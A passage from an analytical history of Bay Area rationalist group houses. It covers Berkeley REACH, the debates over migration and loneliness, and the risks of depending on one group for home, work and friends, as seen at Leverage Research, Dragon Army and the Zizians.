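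She paid the first month's rent of $4,500 herself and spent about $1,000 more on supplies. In April the Centre for Effective Altruism, where she had worked until February, refused her a grant because her group had no track record and no clear measures of success. She then crowdfunded pledges of $2,500 a month in just over two weeks. In June the landlord raised the rent to $6,000. Donors gave about $18,000 that month, according to *Berkeley REACH Supporters Update* (2018), and $11,000 of it went on a deposit. By September the centre was receiving $4,478 a month in pledges and about $1,500 from its guest rooms. The total of about $5,978 was just under the new rent, so there was nothing left to pay a manager.

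The guest rooms at Berkeley REACH were about a quarter full in March and at least three-quarters full in May. In *Reflections on Berkeley REACH*, Spikes reported three to six events a week and about 50 visits in one week of April, possibly including repeat visits. The biggest event, a launch party for a new version of the LessWrong website, drew at least 100 people and spread into the house upstairs. Her figures are rough because she moved the sign-in sheet from a spot where it practically blocked the door, even though visitors signed in most reliably there.

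A critic of the project argued that Berkeley already had plenty of physical spaces, and that a web page where visitors could ask for a couch and houses would be paid for offering one would do the same job more cheaply. The page might have supplied beds, but Spikes had already tried to introduce newcomers to private households, and hardly anyone had taken up the offer. A public building let newcomers visit without first having to impress a host. Before the space was public, a commenter on *Humans need places*, a 2018 essay in favour of shared spaces, had used it to work on the LessWrong website and hold community events.

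REACH was least useful to families, because its rooms had little soundproofing and children could not play in them while adults held a discussion. By the end of 2018, however, it had convinced some early sceptics. Spikes listed $24,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had turned her down in the spring, and $14,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The $38,000 total equalled a little over six months' rent at $6,000 a month, though part of it went on her salary.

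### What lasted

The pandemic closed three-quarters of the group houses in 2020, and they never reopened, according to *reflections on lockdown, two years out*, a resident's account from 2023. If Berkeley had 30 houses before, only seven or eight survived. REACH closed too. The writer's eight-room house, which usually had far more applicants than it could take, was down to three residents at one point, and they considered giving up more than once.

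Some houses broke up because their residents disagreed about how to respond to the virus, since one person's dinner out could expose everyone at home. Before the pandemic, quarrels had seldom ended a house. One LessWrong reader guessed that half of all rationalist houses fell apart through conflict, but another who knew the Bay Area houses well strongly disagreed. In that reader's experience, conflict usually led to one person moving out, and many houses closed amicably because young single people's lives kept changing.

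People came back sooner than the group houses did. *Open Thread 187*, on Scott Alexander's later blog, reported about 125 people at a Berkeley meetup in 2021, not far below the usual attendance before the pandemic, though many of them may have been readers who had never lived in a group house. The lockdown account described the community that formed afterwards as a new one, built by people who had stayed on purpose, mostly the LessWrong team, with almost entirely different locations and leading figures. Its main gathering place became Lighthaven, a campus that the team opened in Berkeley. People still lived in group houses, but nearly all the houses from the 2010s had gone.

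### The wider Bay Area scene

Other people in the region lived like this too. In *Valley Girls*, Wolfe (2013) counted about a dozen technology-focused houses around Silicon Valley. The best known was Rainbow Mansion in Cupertino, founded by engineers and NASA employees in 2006. Applicants answered six questions, including which books they would bring to the library and how they wanted to affect the world, and then came to dinner. Thirty-seven people applied for one vacant room. A founder said the household had not cared about creditworthiness. The group trying to rent Zendo, however, had to consider it.

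Daily life at Rainbow Mansion would have been familiar to a rationalist. Seven residents cooked together and met on Wednesdays to discuss the house. Each had a fixed chore, and a housekeeper came twice a month. One resident paid $950 in rent and $200 for utilities, and visiting entrepreneurs slept in a large room upstairs. The house hosted talks by well-known guests, including Steve Wozniak of Apple. Residents who stayed in their rooms and didn't take part were asked to leave, because the others felt they were wasting a place.

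By 2024 a shared spreadsheet listed 50 co-living houses in the area. *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* (Ruiz and You, 2024) draws on interviews with more than a dozen co-living residents and organisers, and reports many of the same methods that rationalists use, including written manifestos and chores scored in points. Some houses let applicants sublet for up to a few months before the residents voted on whether to admit them. One network of more than two dozen communities used a single application form for all of them.

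The houses differed most in purpose. Solaris, a group of neighbouring flats in San Francisco for people starting AI companies, aimed to free residents from domestic work so they could concentrate on their business. At Treehouse, six adults were raising three children together, sometimes slept three to a room and covered the rent of housemates who were short of money. Rationalist houses fell between the two. Their residents talked constantly about their work, which was often for a charity, but many also expected to find friends and partners in the house.

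Organisers across the scene had begun to want what Alicorn had asked for in 2017. The founder of Solaris, who was 27, no longer wanted to live with 30 people. Another organiser had come to prefer private homes with shared space, and admired a group of families who had knocked down the fences between their gardens. Phil Levin, a founder of Radish, a compound of six buildings in Oakland, told Ruiz and You that people were trying to adapt the group house to starting a family. Since a group of friends was able to obtain a cluster of buildings in the East Bay, the fate of the rationalists' Baugruppe seems to have depended less on Bay Area law than on who was prepared to organise and pay for it.

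## Loneliness in Berkeley and losses in other cities

In 2017 Sarah Constantin lived in Berkeley on a street where her neighbours were friends, which was very rare for her generation. She liked the life there and wanted to raise children in it. But that August she published an essay arguing that the rationalist community was doing badly at projects meant to change the outside world. The essay began the main round of a dispute over whether moving to the Bay Area was good for the people who moved and for the community as a whole. LessWrong's wiki page on the Bay Area dates the dispute from about 2016.

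### Constantin's case for separating friends from colleagues

*The Craft is Not The Community* (Constantin, 2017) argued that the Berkeley community's core value, judged by what it rewarded in practice, was "unconditional tolerance of weirdos". Constantin considered this a good thing. People who did not fit in elsewhere had set up shared houses, planned a Baugruppe and a centre where children could learn without formal schooling, and begun to organise mutual aid. She thought that within ten years they might build a community that looked after its members.

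She believed that the same qualities made the community a poor base for ambitious work. A company has to reject incompetent applicants and expect results from its staff, whereas a neighbourhood exists for its residents' welfare and can't dismiss them. Constantin worked at a drug development company that needed good biologists and data scientists, regardless of who their friends were. Rationalists had founded successful start-ups, but almost never by hiring only other rationalists. She advised people to live with their friends and work with whoever was best at the job. Her advice extended to AI researchers, who she thought gained nothing from recruiting mainly within one social circle.

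The essay names no failed projects and does not compare the community's record with anyone else's, so its central claim is one resident's impression. Constantin did make one claim that readers could check, that rationalists did no better than other educated people on a standard test of cognitive bias, but she had misremembered and had to correct it. Respondents to LessWrong's 2012 survey had done significantly better on such questions than the participants in the original studies. This doesn't show that living in Berkeley improved anyone's reasoning, because the survey was of a website's readers, who may have been good at these questions before they found it.

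A reader objected that rationalists were more than a neighbourhood because they shared a set of ideas, as members of a chess club share an interest in chess. The reader added that rationalists tolerated odd people because they took odd ideas seriously. Constantin answered that this might have been true in about 2012 but no longer was.

### Alarm from outside Berkeley

Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist in New York, accepted Constantin's description and was horrified by it. She had treated the refuge as an achievement and suggested looking for colleagues elsewhere, but he thought it meant the community had lost its purpose. In his view, some of the people most capable of saving the world had moved to a city that encouraged them to live pleasantly, and their old communities had suffered for nothing. He still wanted rationalists to welcome outcasts, but also to expect some commitment to the ideas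 in Yudkowsky's Sequences and to give the highest honour to work that improved the world. He admitted that people living in the area could judge Constantin's account better than he could.

That November, Bendini (2017) published what he believed was the most comprehensive list of the community's faults to date in *The Craft & The Community*, grouping them under demographics, environment and culture. He argued that the Sequences had attracted people who preferred thinking to acting, and that many were also depressed, socially awkward or afraid of confrontation. Volunteers drifted away once a project lost its novelty, leaving its leader with most of the work. In his view, moving to Berkeley made matters worse because the local population had similar weaknesses. If many people in a place break appointments, for instance, everyone stops expecting reliability. Bendini quoted Mowshowitz as saying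 that his plans with friends in the Bay Area went more or less as arranged about half the time.

Part of Bendini's explanation was turnover, which he illustrated with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated. People who expect to meet again have a reason to keep their word. Suppose that two players earn 3 points each if both keep a promise and 1 each if both break it, while someone who cheats an honest partner earns 5 but the partner never cooperates again. If each round has a probability *p* of leading to another, lasting cooperation earns an average of 3/(1 − *p*) points, and cheating from the start earns 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good when *p* is at least one half, which means the players meet for an average of two or more rounds.

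With these numbers, turnover would have to be extremely high for cheating to be worthwhile. The argument applies better to strangers at a party than to housemates, who deal with one another every day. The exception is a housemate who is about to leave. Raymond Arnold, who had organised rationalist events in New York, had seen people who had signed leases walk out of several group houses. Everyone involved acted as if the remaining residents were responsible for filling the room and covering the rent.

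The unreliability Bendini described also occurred far from Berkeley. The Kernel Project, which was linked to Bendini's essay, tried to build a lasting rationalist community in Manchester, England, and had its own group house. One resident reported that the three others left unannounced at the end of the tenancy, owing about £3,000 between them. This was a single house, but it suggests that choosing another city would not have solved the problem.

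Of the three critics, only Constantin lived in the place she described. Mowshowitz built on her account, and Bendini relied on Mowshowitz and on passing remarks he had seen online, so the three essays provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Bendini wrote that people moved to Berkeley full of enthusiasm, went quiet on social media and seemed different six months later. They may have gone quiet only because they now saw their friends in person. Bendini thought MIRI belonged in Berkeley but doubted that most individuals and other organisations did.

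### Why a growing community could feel lonelier

Arnold attended Berkeley's Winter Solstice gathering in 2014 expecting to find a thriving community, but the theme of the evening was that people kept arriving in search of a community that wasn't there. Everyone was trying to get time with a tiny number of well-connected people and seemed lonely. The organisers returned to the theme the next year. In *Project Hufflepuff*, Arnold (2017) wrote that many rationalists felt lonely, even in the close-knit Berkeley cluster. He named the project after the Harry Potter school house known for loyalty and hard work, because he thought the community undervalued those qualities.

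A simple example shows how growth can cause this. Suppose that ten people whom everyone wants to know each spend four evenings a week one-on-one with other members of the community, for a total of 40 evenings. In a community of 100, each of the other 90 people can have one of these evenings about every two weeks, but in a community of 300, each of the other 290 has to wait more than seven weeks. The popular members spend as much time with others as before, but a newcomer is much less likely to get to know them.

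Newcomers could have avoided the queue by making friends with one another, but many did not. Arnold first suspected that many people misunderstood how friendship works, but two years later he put more of the blame on status. In *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission* (Arnold, 2019), he described a single status ladder that seemed to run from new arrivals without friends or skills to people who dealt regularly with billionaires. People who would have felt secure in an ordinary social group compared themselves with those at the top. Those who didn't care about climbing still had friends who did, and who were too busy to spend an idle evening with them.

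Turnover added to the pressure. According to Bendini, people who expected to know each other only briefly tried to impress one another quickly, and some steered every conversation towards the subject they knew best. A Bay Area resident who commented on *Project Hufflepuff* complained that at least three members had asked for free translation, a website or a donation after the commenter mentioned a useful skill. The commenter noticed that these people were less blunt with established members.

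About 40 people met at the office of MIRI and CFAR in April 2017 to discuss what to do. Some of them planned a welcoming committee, whose members would go to events and look out for anyone who seemed new or uncomfortable. Sarah Spikes volunteered to remind people of their promises, and by the end of the year she was planning REACH. In 2018 a rationalist who lived on the other side of the country and was donating to REACH thought the isolation had eased a great deal, because so many group houses were now close together and the online groups were easy to join.

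All of this evidence is anecdotal. The Solstice is the strongest example, because its organisers made loneliness the theme of a public ceremony two years in a row and must have expected the audience to recognise it. Nobody in the dispute produced figures comparing newcomers with longer-term residents, or with rationalists who had stayed at home. Bendini cited surveys in which rationalists everywhere reported being diagnosed with depression at more than twice the usual rate, so some of the lonely people in Berkeley may have been just as lonely before they came.

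### Arnold's village and mission

Arnold moved from New York to Berkeley in the summer of 2017, during the argument over Constantin's essay. He said he had felt a buzz in the air on every visit, a sense that of course saving the world was something a person might do. His 2019 essay distinguished two things that drew people like him, the "village" and the "mission". The village is a home among like-minded people, and it succeeds if its members flourish. The mission is the effort to secure a good future for everyone, and it succeeds only if it changes the world. For the people who first gathered in Berkeley, the mission meant preventing an AI catastrophe.

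Like Constantin, Arnold thought these aims call for different attitudes. The people running the mission must be able to tell someone they are not good enough for a job. The village should look after members who are ill or depressed, but it can't look after everybody, so it needs some limit on who belongs. He also wanted people to be able to earn respect for what they did in the village without competing with those who worked on the mission.

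Arnold disagreed with Constantin about how far the mission and the village could be separated. He had watched several groups of atheists try to create something like a church and fail, because they had no common purpose and did not get along especially well. He thought Berkeley's rationalists had avoided this because the mission gave them a shared story about their place in the world, and he expected the village to fall apart without it.

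A reader replied that Arnold was wrong to think of villages as naturally bound together. The reader argued that most settlements in history were temporary, and that the old villages people remember are the few that lasted. They survived because they had a variety of trades, marriage between families and freedom from constant attack. On this view, the rationalists' dependence on the tech industry and a single cause was a weakness, however inspiring the cause. Arnold thought survivorship could be part of the explanation, but still believed that shared work produced real bonds, citing volunteers, soldiers and theatre companies.

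The mission also competed with the village for staff. Arnold observed that many of the people best able to run a community soon took jobs at mission organisations. He considered this regrettable but usually right, since the mission mattered more. To limit the damage, he suggested a kind of tax on its workers, who would help at events, give the occasional party or keep a bed free for someone in trouble. He also advised anyone others relied on to train a replacement, including people about to leave another city for Berkeley.

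### What other cities lost

A local meetup can depend on very few people. mingyuan, who had run a group in Chicago, interviewed members and organisers of eight groups around the world and found that almost all the successful ones had at least two people in charge. If one of them leaves for Berkeley, the other may give up, and if both leave, the group probably shuts down. Fewer people in that city then become rationalists, including some who would later have moved to Berkeley themselves. One discouraged organiser wrote that old friends had moved away and the new members were about ten years younger. The organiser did not want to mother people who would also move to Berkeley as soon as they developed any initiative.

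The clearest recorded loss was in Chicago, where mingyuan joined a group in March 2015. It lasted three months before all four other members moved to the Bay Area to work for effective altruist organisations. mingyuan thought they had made the right choice, but also saw local reasons why Chicago struggled to keep a group going. The city is so spread out that the meetups lost nearly all the students from its South Side university when they moved downtown, and it has fewer programmers than some other big cities. Seattle had kept a large community because many of its members did not want to leave jobs at firms such as Amazon and Microsoft.

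New York lost prominent members, but migration to the Bay Area was not its only problem. Its group, which dates from 2009, is the oldest local community, according to *Meetups & Local Communities (topic)*. Arnold said that members took on very ambitious projects in 2012, and that two years later the projects were failing or exhausting the people who ran them, and nobody was well enough to support anyone else. The Bay Area was attracting New York's most active members at the same time, but it did not cause the exhaustion. Another member said that the city lost several key people, probably including Constantin, because MetaMed, Michael Vassar's company, failed.

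When Arnold left too, others had to take over New York's Solstice. One was a final-year university student who had been coming to meetups only since April. This shows that few experienced organisers remained, but also that the event could survive losing one. Another New Yorker came home from a CFAR workshop determined to improve the ordinary Tuesday meetings. The group had since found new members and a second venue in a penthouse, and had hosted a famous writer.

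In Vancouver, comparison with Berkeley seems to have done more harm than people moving away. Gaensbauer, an organiser there, replied to the dispute in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018). The local rationalists had never blamed the Bay Area for their troubles, but they had made themselves miserable by dwelling on how inadequate they seemed beside it. After CFAR workshops, many also mistook the excitement of a big event for everyday life in Berkeley. Gaensbauer proposed that local groups work harder to give people reasons to stay. He sympathised with groups that had lost the people they needed for projects, but much less with those that simply wanted a fairer share of pleasant company.

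Organisers also gave up for reasons unrelated to migration. *Meetups*, a later post on why such groups stagnate, quotes Bendini as saying he had stopped running his own because the meetings provided so little value. Most people came just to chat, and he thought they were content with that.

The available figures don't support the idea that Berkeley emptied rationalist groups in other cities. In autumn 2019 the blogger behind Slate Star Codex toured American meetups with a few effective altruists from the Bay Area. For the blog's *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective* (2019), organisers reported how many newcomers had joined their mailing lists. In the 40 groups with usable answers, the new names averaged 77 per cent of previous regular attendance. The average was 170 per cent for groups on the tour and 58 per cent for the others. The retrospective described the overall increase as implausibly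 large, and many people who sign a list never return. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) listed gatherings in more than 180 cities.

These numbers count readers and events, but the critics mainly worried about losing capable leaders. A city can hold a meetup every spring even after everyone who might have started an organisation there has left. Still, the figures show that people in many places were willing to organise and attend events long after Mowshowitz and Bendini had described local communities as hollowed out.

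### Whether moving was worth it

One defender of Berkeley thought the critics had mistaken a stage in the movement's growth for a permanent condition. The defender argued that new religions often gather in one place before they spread, and compared a rationalist outside Berkeley to a Mormon outside Utah a century ago. The comparison leaves out movements that gathered and then disappeared, and the defender acknowledged that early Christians had spread across the Roman Empire without first settling together. Anyone who expected an AI catastrophe soon could also object that there was no time to wait for the movement to spread.

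mingyuan, despite having seen the Chicago group collapse, made the strongest claim in favour of moving. As LessWrong's wiki page on the Bay Area quotes it from February 2018, going to the Bay Area was among the best things a person could do about existential risk. People there could work for organisations that shared their aims and find partners for new ones. The post now recommends "a major hub" instead, which leaves room for other cities.

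The case for moving is strongest if time is short. Suppose an organiser who stays at home persuades one equally capable person every two years to start working on existential risk, while an organiser who moves does the work personally and recruits nobody. Over four years, moving produces four years of work and staying produces two. Over six years the results are equal, and over ten, staying produces twenty years of work and moving produces ten. A participant in the 2018 discussion said that if time was short enough, people might be right to let everything else go for now and repair the damage later, but thought they could probably do both, since money was not running out and nobody knew how much time there was.

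CFAR's 2017 impact report identified participants whose expected impact on the world had increased. Of that group, 29 per cent said they had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7 per cent of the other participants. Moving was one of the strongest predictors of being in the group, as LessWrong's wiki page notes. However, people who were already determined to work on existential risk had more reason to move, so their prior commitment may explain the difference as much as the move does. The figures also count only gains among CFAR's participants and omit any losses in the cities they left.

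*Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?*, a December 2025 post by a Boston organiser, describes a composite of several people who moved to Berkeley after a wonderful weekend at Lighthaven, a conference campus there. They discovered that about half their new friends lived elsewhere and that the others were often busy. Some people who moved never became as involved as they wanted, and a few left with hard feelings. The organiser advised readers to find out where the people they had enjoyed meeting lived, and suggested Boston and Baltimore as alternatives.

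Arnold, who still lived in Berkeley, endorsed the post. He warned that the community there was unusually professional, and that having so many events to choose from could make it harder to find a community. Another reader had moved from New York and was thriving as they had not in any other city. This reader wanted to see rationalist friends in nearly every free hour and had settled in easily, but had heard that some people who came without a job in the field took years to find a good group of friends.

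## When home, job and friends depend on the same people

Newcomers who settled in the Bay Area sometimes got a room, a salary and most of their friends from the same small group of people. This saved money and made it easy to start projects, but one quarrel could put their home, job and friendships at risk.

### The price of objecting

Someone who falls out with an employer can usually resign and keep their home and friends. If the employer also runs their house and employs their friends, resigning may mean losing job, home and friends at once, so people will put up with more before they object.

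Suppose that changing jobs would cost someone $4,000 in lost wages, moving would cost $3,000, and they would pay $10,000 to keep their friends. If their home and friends don't depend on their job, resigning costs $4,000. If resigning also brings an 80 per cent chance of having to move and a 50 per cent chance of losing the friends, the expected cost is $4,000 + $2,400 + $5,000, or $11,400. The employer can then make this person's life nearly three times as unpleasant before they would be better off leaving.

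High rents make moving more expensive, and someone with no savings may not be able to find another room in the area. A foreigner whose visa depends on the job may also have to leave the country.

Plentiful tech jobs reduce this dependence. In 2020, when MIRI was considering a move to rural New Hampshire, one of its employees warned in *Location Discussion Takeaways* of an "all-in or all-out dynamic", in which rationalists would have nothing in such a place except MIRI and could find it frightening even to consider leaving. The post quotes another rationalist as saying that the Bay Area has many well-paid jobs, especially for programmers, so people there can change jobs without having to move or make new friends.

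Tech jobs can make it easier to leave such a group, but they help programmers more than anyone else. Ozy Brennan's August 2025 magazine investigation, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, found that most members of the community's dysfunctional groups were in a precarious position. Many were mentally ill, traumatised or unemployed, and some could barely afford a place to sleep. The tech industry offered them no easy way out, and they still had to pay Bay Area rents.

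A person who depends on one group also hears fewer independent opinions. If four friends from different parts of someone's life each have a 30 per cent chance of approving of a bad idea, all four will approve less than 1 per cent of the time. If the four live together and got the idea from the same source, the chance that they all approve could be close to 30 per cent, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that the idea is good.

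A leader can exploit this. According to Brennan, the leader of Black Lotus, a rationalist camp at Burning Man, asked several followers to talk to anyone who objected to his behaviour. If only one of them took the leader's side, he sent that one. If four followers each had a 25 per cent chance of siding with him, he had a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one who did.

### Leverage Research

Leverage Research came closest to providing everything its members needed. Geoff Anders founded it in 2011 to improve the world by studying psychology, society and research methods. Its staff lived and worked together in shared houses, first in Brooklyn and then in Oakland. According to *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (The New York Times, 2025), Leverage hosted the 2013 effective altruism summit in the Oakland house that was its live-in headquarters.

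Leverage had standing in the movement. *Leverage Research*, a critical review from 2018, put its spending from 2012 to 2016 at $2.02 million, plus $310,000 by an associated institute. Together, these average about $466,000 a year, close to what the Singularity Institute was spending in about 2010. The reviewer also credited Leverage with a second summit in 2014 and with contributing to a CFAR class.

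Leverage disbanded the original project in 2019 and re-formed as a small institute that studies how new sciences begin. The main public dispute about the original project started in September 2021, when an outsider anonymously published *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*. The outsider had become friends with a few members between 2016 and 2018 but had never been a member. A Leverage spokesperson, who had joined only after the original project ended, replied in the comments. Both therefore relied largely on what other people had told them.

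| Subject | The anonymous post | Leverage's account |
|---|---|---|
| Living in the building | Perhaps half the members lived there, and Leverage particularly encouraged new ones to | New staff usually stayed for a few months, and at one point fewer than a third of the staff lived there |
| Psychological sessions | Leverage expected paid members to take part, with a trainer who also assessed their work | Nobody ever had to take part |
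| Publishing | Members had to sign an agreement not to publish almost anything | From 2012 to 2016 members needed permission for long pieces online, and usually got it |
| Relationships at work | Anders had relationships with three women on the staff over ten years | Confirmed; all three were consensual, and Leverage had no policy on dating |

Both figures for the number of residents may be right, since they could refer to different years. Both sides agree about the relationships, which the anonymous author considered questionable management but not necessarily harmful.

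The disagreement over psychological sessions is more important. Leverage used a technique called charting, in which a trainer helps someone map how their goals and beliefs are connected and resolve their problems. Some outsiders who tried it told the anonymous author it had helped them greatly. Some members who did a lot of it said it had left them feeling dissociated and fragmented, which they found hard to reverse.

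A commenter who disputed Leverage's reply said that trainers created a strong expectation that trainees would take part, even if participation was officially optional. Both accounts could be accurate. A member could refuse without breaking any rule, but the person they refused might also assess their work and might live in the same building.

Leverage's rules on publishing made it harder to get an outside view. The anonymous author knew of someone who was sternly reprimanded for starting a personal blog on an unrelated subject without permission. Leverage's spokesperson replied that, as far as Anders could remember, it had never refused permission for ordinary personal writing, but accepted that its policy had made some normal conversations with outsiders harder. According to Brennan, research groups inside Leverage also kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier groups couldn't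 see the others' problems.

The wider community added to the isolation. People from Leverage found they had to justify or apologise for the organisation at parties, so they went to fewer. One former employee, who remembered colleagues as kind and thoughtful, said the worst part of working there was the hostility of effective altruists and rationalists, which included hate mail. The hostility distanced this person from people they respected outside Leverage.

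Members therefore had good reasons to rely on Leverage, which handled their meals, transport and even post. Researchers usually socialised and dated within the group, and when charting brought on a mental health crisis, Leverage stepped in to help. Some of those who left felt helpless, according to Brennan. The anonymous author reported a belief within Leverage that it alone had a plan that could save the world, so leaving may also have felt like giving up on it.

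The best evidence of this dependence comes from a long, largely favourable history of Leverage that its former head of operations published in December 2021. Although she was defending the project and had no wish to make it look like a trap, she wrote that the break-up had been very bad for people who had relied on Leverage for their friends, income, romantic prospects and reputation.

### The former members' accounts

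The harshest account of Leverage came from a former researcher in October 2021. Anders apologised and described the account as basically honest and very courageous, and Leverage offered to pay for former employees' therapy. Other former members remembered Leverage very differently. One called it the best intellectual environment of their life. Another could hardly recall anyone giving orders and said people often wanted more direction.

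Leverage published the results of its own inquiry in April 2022. A reader who had followed the dispute closely found it plausible that three to five of about 45 people (7 to 11 per cent) had had extremely negative experiences. But the reader thought the report made too little of the fact that people with largely negative experiences had refused to speak to the investigators. Members had also made an agreement when the project broke up, which began with a promise to be generally positive about one another, and some may still have felt bound by it.

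Shared housing cannot fully explain what went wrong at Leverage, because its research groups fared so differently. Brennan's interviewees said that groups with practical goals, such as the one that developed a cryptocurrency, tended to work reasonably well. The worst groups spent up to ten hours at a time examining one another's minds. Brennan found that the same person in those groups could be both victim and perpetrator. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be unable to sleep because of panic attacks from a session she had undergone herself.

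Accounts of the break-up also differ. Hesketh-Rowe, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2018 before joining Leverage, said in 2019 that the teams had developed their own cultures and plans, and that many of the staff did not want the central direction Leverage had come to need. Brennan's interviewees described factions that fought one another with occult rituals. Researchers had started using "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that could pass from one person to another, and over time many came to take the occult literally. Both explanations could be true, since teams that believed they were fighting in this way would have been hard to bring under one management. But the 2019 account left out most of what former members later found important.

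### Dragon Army

Dragon Army was a Berkeley group house whose members agreed in advance to strict rules. Its founder proposed it on LessWrong in 2017 and named it after a team of child soldiers in the science fiction novel *Ender's Game*. It was to have one leader, high standards and an "up-or-out" rule, under which members who did not keep up would have to leave. People joked that it was the authoritarian version of rationalist housing. The founder wanted the house to improve its members and to complete projects that needed long-term coordination.

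Readers argued about the risks before anyone moved in. Scott Alexander came to think the plan was a very bad idea and that people should press the founder to change it. Another commenter pointed out that members who failed would still owe rent until they found a replacement, even if they could no longer bear to live there. At $1,000 a month, a member who took two months to find a replacement would pay $2,000 for an empty room, on top of rent for a new place.

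A third commenter thought the leader would have very little real power. This commenter assumed that everyone had signed the lease, so the leader could not evict anybody, even a resident who refused to do press-ups. The leader could only exclude that resident from the experiment, which would hurt only if they cared about it. The legal point is fair, but people who join a house like this probably care a great deal about what the others think of them.

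The house ran for six months, from autumn 2017 to spring 2018, with mostly disappointing results. In *Dragon Army Retrospective* (2018), the founder gave it a B- compared with an ordinary rationalist house, but a D- compared with its charter's promises. He gave himself a D and the ten other members grades from D- to B+.

One member agreed with the general verdict, saying that the house had been perhaps 10 to 30 per cent better than what the same people would have managed without the structure, but had basically failed at its stated goals. The member was glad to have tried it and expected to stay for the next stage. Another complained that group exercise took effort and brought little benefit, and that even the weekly dinners were less enjoyable than they could have been.

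These complaints are about a wasted evening and don't resemble the harm that some members reported at Leverage, so strict rules alone don't seem to cause that kind of harm. Dragon Army was also much smaller than Leverage and lasted six months instead of eight years. Its critics had spoken up before it opened, so unhappy members knew that many outsiders would sympathise.

### Brennan's explanation

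Brennan spoke to ten people associated with various rationalist groups, including Leverage, Black Lotus and the group known as the Zizians, and also to people who had known the early community. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included Brennan's former partners and clients. They were probably more open with Brennan than they would have been with a stranger, but a journalist with no friends in the community might have judged it more harshly.

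Brennan estimates that the community has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, though some of the groups seem harmless. Brennan partly blames Yudkowsky's Sequences, which give the impression that readers can learn to think well enough to solve their own problems and join the few people who shape humanity's future. That appeals most to people with serious problems, and some of them want an authority who will perfect them and give them a part to play. Yudkowsky has shown little interest in being that authority, but others have been willing to take that role.

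Rationalists also admire people who act on the full implications of their beliefs, even when this means breaking ordinary rules. This is dangerous if the belief is wrong, and more so if it came from somebody else. Several interviewees were particularly worried about consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. If AI may soon kill everyone, almost any sacrifice can seem justified. The leader of Black Lotus persuaded some followers that he would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that it therefore made sense to spend unlimited time and money on him.

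Most of the interviewees insisted that such beliefs were the main cause of the trouble and that isolation had only made it worse. Many academics who study abusive groups think instead that the control comes from isolation, threats or lack of sleep, and that the beliefs are rationalisations. One person from Black Lotus thought its cynical view of human nature had done more damage than the alleged sexual boundary violations or pressure to take drugs. The leader taught that people outside the group always acted from hidden selfish motives, and this person took a long time to trust anyone again.

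The interviewees deserve to be taken seriously, but they may have underestimated how much their surroundings affected them. People remember the ideas they argued about more easily than the effects of who paid for dinner. At Leverage, even deciding whose turn it was to collect the groceries meant working around other people's beliefs in magic. Colleagues who held the same beliefs but lived apart could have bought their groceries without this difficulty.

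Mike Blume told Brennan that he had been coming out of a very depressed and dysfunctional period when he moved into the house on Benton Street, and that he got out of bed in the morning because he believed the future of the universe depended on it. He thought nobody could live like that forever without burning out. He was about as dependent as anyone at Leverage and at least as convinced, but he went on to get his first programming job. He now works as a programmer and donates to charity.

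Brennan concludes that Blume did well because the people around him directed his idealism towards useful skills, which also made it easier for him to leave. At Leverage, by contrast, many people spent years studying themselves and one another, a skill other employers had little use for. Brennan also noticed that, across all the groups, those that wrote software or papers, or built a dome at Burning Man, could see whether they were succeeding, unlike those absorbed in their own relationships.

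### The Zizians

The Zizians are the best-known of these groups and have the weakest connection with housing. They are a loose group of vegan anarchists whom reports have linked to six violent deaths. Brennan warns that any account of the group's inner workings is speculative, because it has no former members who could describe them.

According to Brennan, some members stabbed their landlord with a katana, and others had a shoot-out with the police. Brennan attributes both to an obscure version of decision theory (the study of rational choice) in which a person should always escalate when threatened. Brennan, writing in August 2025, adds that police later arrested a man for allegedly murdering the main witness in the case against several members.

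The man seems to have had little contact with the group's leader except through her blog. If so, he did not need to live with the group to act on its ideas. The group's relationship with its landlord also does not fit the pattern, because members at Leverage wanted the approval of the people who controlled the housing, whereas this group is accused of attacking its landlord. However, members did tend to cut themselves off from their friends, and people who knew them said they would disappear from the internet for months. One interviewee did not regard the Zizians as an example of a household that shuts out the world and talks itself into strange beliefs, but Brennan was inclined to disagree.

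### Ordinary houses and vulnerable people

Most rationalist houses were not like this. Berkeley and San Francisco had about 38 before the pandemic, while Brennan's half a dozen troubled groups span the community's whole history, and one of them was a festival camp. Brennan found the community "remarkably functional" overall, and more given to mutual support and vegan-friendly barbecues than to anything sinister. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people but that their dysfunction is more interesting, and an abusive workplace does get more attention if the people in it believe in demons.

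Group houses that were nothing like cults could still have serious problems. The New York Times mentions claims of sexual harassment in group houses, but doesn't say which houses or how many. Someone who accuses a housemate of harassment may have to keep living with them, and may lose friends who take the other side.

Another possible explanation is that troubled people were more likely to join. Suppose that 10 per cent of vulnerable people and 2 per cent of everyone else end up in an abusive group, wherever they live. If 40 per cent of a community's members are vulnerable, 5.2 per cent of its members will end up in such a group, compared with 2.8 per cent in a population where 10 per cent are vulnerable. The community would look nearly twice as dangerous even though living there had not raised anyone's risk.

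Brennan agrees that the Sequences attract vulnerable people, and notes that transgender people are particularly likely to be in these groups because their families often cut them off. But vulnerability doesn't explain why Blume recovered in one shared house while others got worse elsewhere. An interviewee who knew members of many such groups had seen some people have very good experiences and others very bad ones in the same organisation. She thought one of the main differences was whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. On this view, living and working at Leverage was fairly safe only for people with savings, skills and friends elsewhere.

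Brennan therefore advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and to be wary of a demanding group if they have nowhere else to go. Friends outside such a group can help a member by staying in touch and talking about ordinary things, without making them defend the group.

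## Why the community did not move away

Many rationalists in Berkeley disliked living there. In September 2020 a MIRI employee started a long debate about leaving with her essay *The rationalist community's location problem*. She wrote that people had been telling Berkeley's rationalists to live somewhere better since the first of them arrived, but nobody agreed on where. The candidates included New York, Prague, Blackpool, a castle, a private island and "wherever the speaker is from". She had always dismissed the idea because several hundred people had jobs, homes and friends in Berkeley, and getting them all to leave together seemed too hard.

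### Why nobody wants to leave first

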